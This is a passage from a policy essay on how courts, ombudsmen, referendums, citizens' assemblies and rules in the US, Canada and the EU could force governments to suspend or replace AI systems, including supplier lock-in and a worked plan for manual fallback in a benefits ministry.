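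A court can act within days. Judges in many countries can suspend an arrangement while they decide whether it is lawful, as Albania's did with part of a decree about Tirana's mayor. They often compare the harm of letting the arrangement continue with the harm of stopping it. A ministry that has no other way to pay benefits will probably be allowed to continue, which rewards ministries for having no fallback. Litigants can also abuse suspension, as when a company that a tax model has selected for inspection sues just to gain time.

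Most ombudsmen can only make recommendations, so giving one the power to stop a system would require a new law. The ombudsman would also need access to the facts. Officials misled the Australian ombudsman who investigated Robodebt, and his report cleared the scheme even though it was unlawful. A government could appoint an ally who wouldn't use the power, or a hostile ombudsman could use it against a policy he disliked. A time limit and a right of appeal would reduce the second risk but not the first.

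Referendums are the strongest way for citizens to trigger a suspension or replacement. In Switzerland, 50,000 signatures collected within 100 days force a national vote on a new federal law. In March 2021 Swiss voters rejected a law that would have let private companies issue electronic identity cards, and in September 2025 they narrowly accepted a state-run version. In effect, they changed the supplier before the system started. This kind of referendum requires a law to vote on, so it can't stop a ministry that has gradually come to follow an AI system's advice routinely. For that, voters would need the right to propose a ban themselves. A rival supplier could abuse referendums by paying people to collect signatures, and a government could use its own chatbots to defend the system.

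In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people hear evidence over several weekends and make recommendations. Irish voters removed their constitution's ban on abortion in 2018 after an assembly recommended changing it. But an assembly usually only advises, so a government can take the advice it likes and go ahead with its plans, as Amsterdam's did with its participation council. Whoever picks the witnesses can influence the result, and ministers can call an assembly just to postpone a decision. An assembly would have more force if parliament had to vote on its recommendations by a fixed date.

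If the opposition had access to the ministry's system, its members could rerun the forecast for Westhaven with the winter traffic report included and show voters the difference, though access wouldn't stop anything by itself. They could abuse it by leaking patient data or by publishing the one bad answer in a hundred. The government could read the opposition's questions to learn its plans, so an independent body, such as parliament's research service, should run the opposition's copy.

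### What the rules require in late 2026

The United States has the clearest rule requiring a government to stop using an AI system. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects and keep monitoring it. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they meet these requirements, and they must "safely discontinue" any use that doesn't comply.

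A human signature doesn't exempt a system from the American federal rule, so if that rule applied in Westhaven, it would probably cover a system whose closure list officials routinely adopted. A minister who only consulted the system could argue that its advice wasn't a principal basis for her decision.

The duty also has large exceptions. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". That argument is easier to make when the agency depends more on the system. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver, which gives critics something to challenge. Small pilots are exempt, and a system needs a fail-safe only "when practicable". The memo gives the public no rights, so a citizen can't use it to make an agency stop using a system. It sets an expiry date for a council of agencies' AI officers but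 not for any AI system.

A later administration could also withdraw the memo, which replaced one from the Biden administration. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both memos to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. The minimum practices survived a change of party, which is mildly encouraging.

Canada's binding directive on automated decisions sorts systems into four levels by likely impact. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments must publish an assessment before using a system and review it on a schedule, and higher levels require more human involvement. The 2023 version of the directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, required a person to make the final decision at the higher levels. Departments also needed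 a plan for carrying on if the system became unavailable, which comes close to requiring that someone can take over. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, had to approve any system at the highest level and could choose the penalty for breaking the rules.

The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing and make senior officials more accountable, as the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*. The directive would cover Joan Pell's disability claim even though an officer signed the refusal. But it doesn't cover the tax agency, or AI that supports policy decisions, for which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* only suggests voluntary compliance. Joan could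 challenge her own refusal, but neither she nor a thousand other claimants could force a department to stop using the system. Parliament hasn't filled the gap, because a general AI bill lapsed before the 2025 election, as Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues explain in *Canada Trends and Developments* (2026).

The EU's AI Act comes closest to meeting the four requirements, at least on paper. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that a person can interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar. Under Article 26, a public body that has reason to think such a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and tell the regulator. Anyone can complain to the regulator, which can order a system's withdrawal but doesn't have to. The act doesn't require a benefits office to keep enough trained staff to work without the system. The duties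 on high-risk systems don't apply yet, because they were delayed along with Article 86. The act's bans, such as those on some kinds of social scoring, already apply.

The Council of Europe's AI convention would require countries to provide remedies and to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but it isn't in force yet. It needs five ratifications, three of them from members of the Council of Europe (encyclopedia article, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The European Union, which isn't a member, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October the EU was still the only one of 21 signatories to have done so (Dutch government's Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Albania signed in June 2026, while its Constitutional Court was still considering the case about Diella. Even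 once the convention is in force, an Albanian who wanted Diella switched off would probably need a national law that set out how.

### Leaving the supplier

A ministry can more easily obey a duty to stop using an AI system if it can replace the system. Suppliers can make replacement difficult, a problem known as lock-in. If the supplier holds the only usable copy of the ministry's records and instructions, switching may cost so much that the ministry keeps a system it would prefer to drop.

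A good contract would give the ministry its data, system prompts, logs and test cases in a form that a competitor could use. It would also require the old supplier to keep its system running alongside the new one for perhaps six months, so that officials could compare their answers. American agencies should keep sufficient rights to their data, but the Office of Management and Budget only asks them to "consider" terms that prevent lock-in. Its companion memo on buying AI is firmer about supervision, requiring contracts to let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate a system, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

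Canada's 2023 directive required departments to hold every released version of a supplier's software. This works for a program installed on a government computer, but it is harder with a leading language model because most companies run these only on their own servers. A ministry can keep its own copy of a model that the supplier has published for download, though that model may be weaker.

Exit terms may also be missing if a government doesn't regard the arrangement as a purchase. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that officials at Britain's technology department call their partnerships with AI companies "collaborations" rather than "procurement". A member of parliament would therefore have good reason to ask whether the partnerships have exit terms, though the label doesn't show that they lack them.

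If a ministry can easily replace its AI system, a minister could abuse this by changing suppliers until one recommended what she already wanted, or by giving the work to a donor. Publishing the reasons for each change and a comparison of the old and new systems would make this harder. Suppliers can also withdraw, as OpenAI did when it shut off the chatbot of a mayoral candidate in Cheyenne. A ministry with no replacement ready could lose its AI system because a company changed its policy, even if no citizen had asked for the system to be suspended.

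### Could the losing side cripple the government?

A party that has just lost an election may have enough members to fill a new petition every few months. If each petition could halt the benefits system, the party could stop the newly elected government from carrying out its programme, and claimants would have to wait for their money. The replacement may also be no better than the system. When Amsterdam's staff screened applications without the model, they wrongly investigated women more often than men.

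The best reply is that a suspension should stop the government from using the AI system but leave its policy in place. Officers would still pay benefits under the same rules, though more slowly. A petition could start a review without suspending the system, the law could limit petitions to one a year for each system, and the governing majority could vote publicly to restart a suspended system. The losing party would then gain a delay and a debate about evidence, both roughly within an opposition's normal role.

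Opponents could use a petition to suspend the AI system as a way to disrupt the government, but this would do less harm if the ministry had a fallback. If a government can't pay benefits without one company's model, a cyberattack or the company's bankruptcy could cripple it as easily as a petition could. The risk of disruption is therefore a better argument for a high petition threshold and a well-rehearsed fallback than for making the system difficult to remove. Some risk remains with very large systems, because slower decisions also hurt people, and a determined opposition might think a few months of chaos worth the effort.

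### From petition to manual fallback

Suppose a benefits ministry uses a model to help decide 2,000 disability claims a week. An officer can finish 40 claims a week with the model and 10 without it, so the ministry employs 50 officers. If 50,000 people sign a petition, the law requires an ombudsman to test the system. She can suspend it for 90 days, and parliament must vote on its future before the suspension ends.

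| Day | What happens | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Joan and other claimants start a petition | They may not know that a model read their claims |
| 60 | The petition reaches 50,000 signatures | |
| 75 | Election officials finish checking the signatures | **Delay:** the ministry disputes them one by one |
| 105 | The ombudsman finishes her tests and orders a suspension | **Delay:** the contract bars outside testing, or the supplier has replaced the version that refused Joan |
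| 119 | The ministry switches the model off after two weeks' notice | **Delay:** a court freezes the order until a full hearing |
| 120 | Officers start deciding claims from the original records | **Lost skills:** officers hired in the past three years have never worked without a recommendation |
| 195 | Parliament votes to end, replace or restart the system | **Lost skills:** the backlog is so large that members feel they have to restart it |
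| 209 | The suspension ends | **Delay:** parliament hasn't voted, and the system returns by default |

Even if nothing goes wrong, the model helps decide another 34,000 claims before anyone switches it off. The ombudsman would therefore need the power to act immediately in serious cases. If a court freezes her order for a year, the election may come before the freeze ends.

The takeover by human officers is the step most likely to fail. Without the model, 50 officers can decide only 500 of the 2,000 claims that arrive each week, so the backlog would grow by 1,500 a week, or about 19,500 over the three-month suspension. Training new officers may take six months. The ministry therefore has to prepare before anyone starts a petition.

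The ministry could have officers decide 5% of claims entirely by hand all year round. That is 100 claims a week, which would take ten officers, and 48 others could handle the remaining 1,900 with the model. The ministry would need 58 officers instead of 50, and it could rotate them so that everyone stayed in practice. It could also plant errors to test whether they still noticed mistakes. The ombudsman could compare the claims decided by hand with the rest. Amsterdam could no longer make that comparison once its model took over all the screening.

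Eight extra officers would preserve the skills, but they couldn't keep up with 2,000 claims a week. If half of the claims are renewals, the ministry could extend those payments for three months without a review. That leaves 1,000 new claims a week, enough work for 100 officers, so the ministry would have to borrow 42 people who used to do the job and now work in other departments. It would also have to review about 13,000 postponed renewals afterwards. The plan is feasible if the ministry knows who those 42 people are and they still work in government. If they left when the ministry started using the model, parliament will probably restart the model on day 195, regardless of what the ombudsman found.
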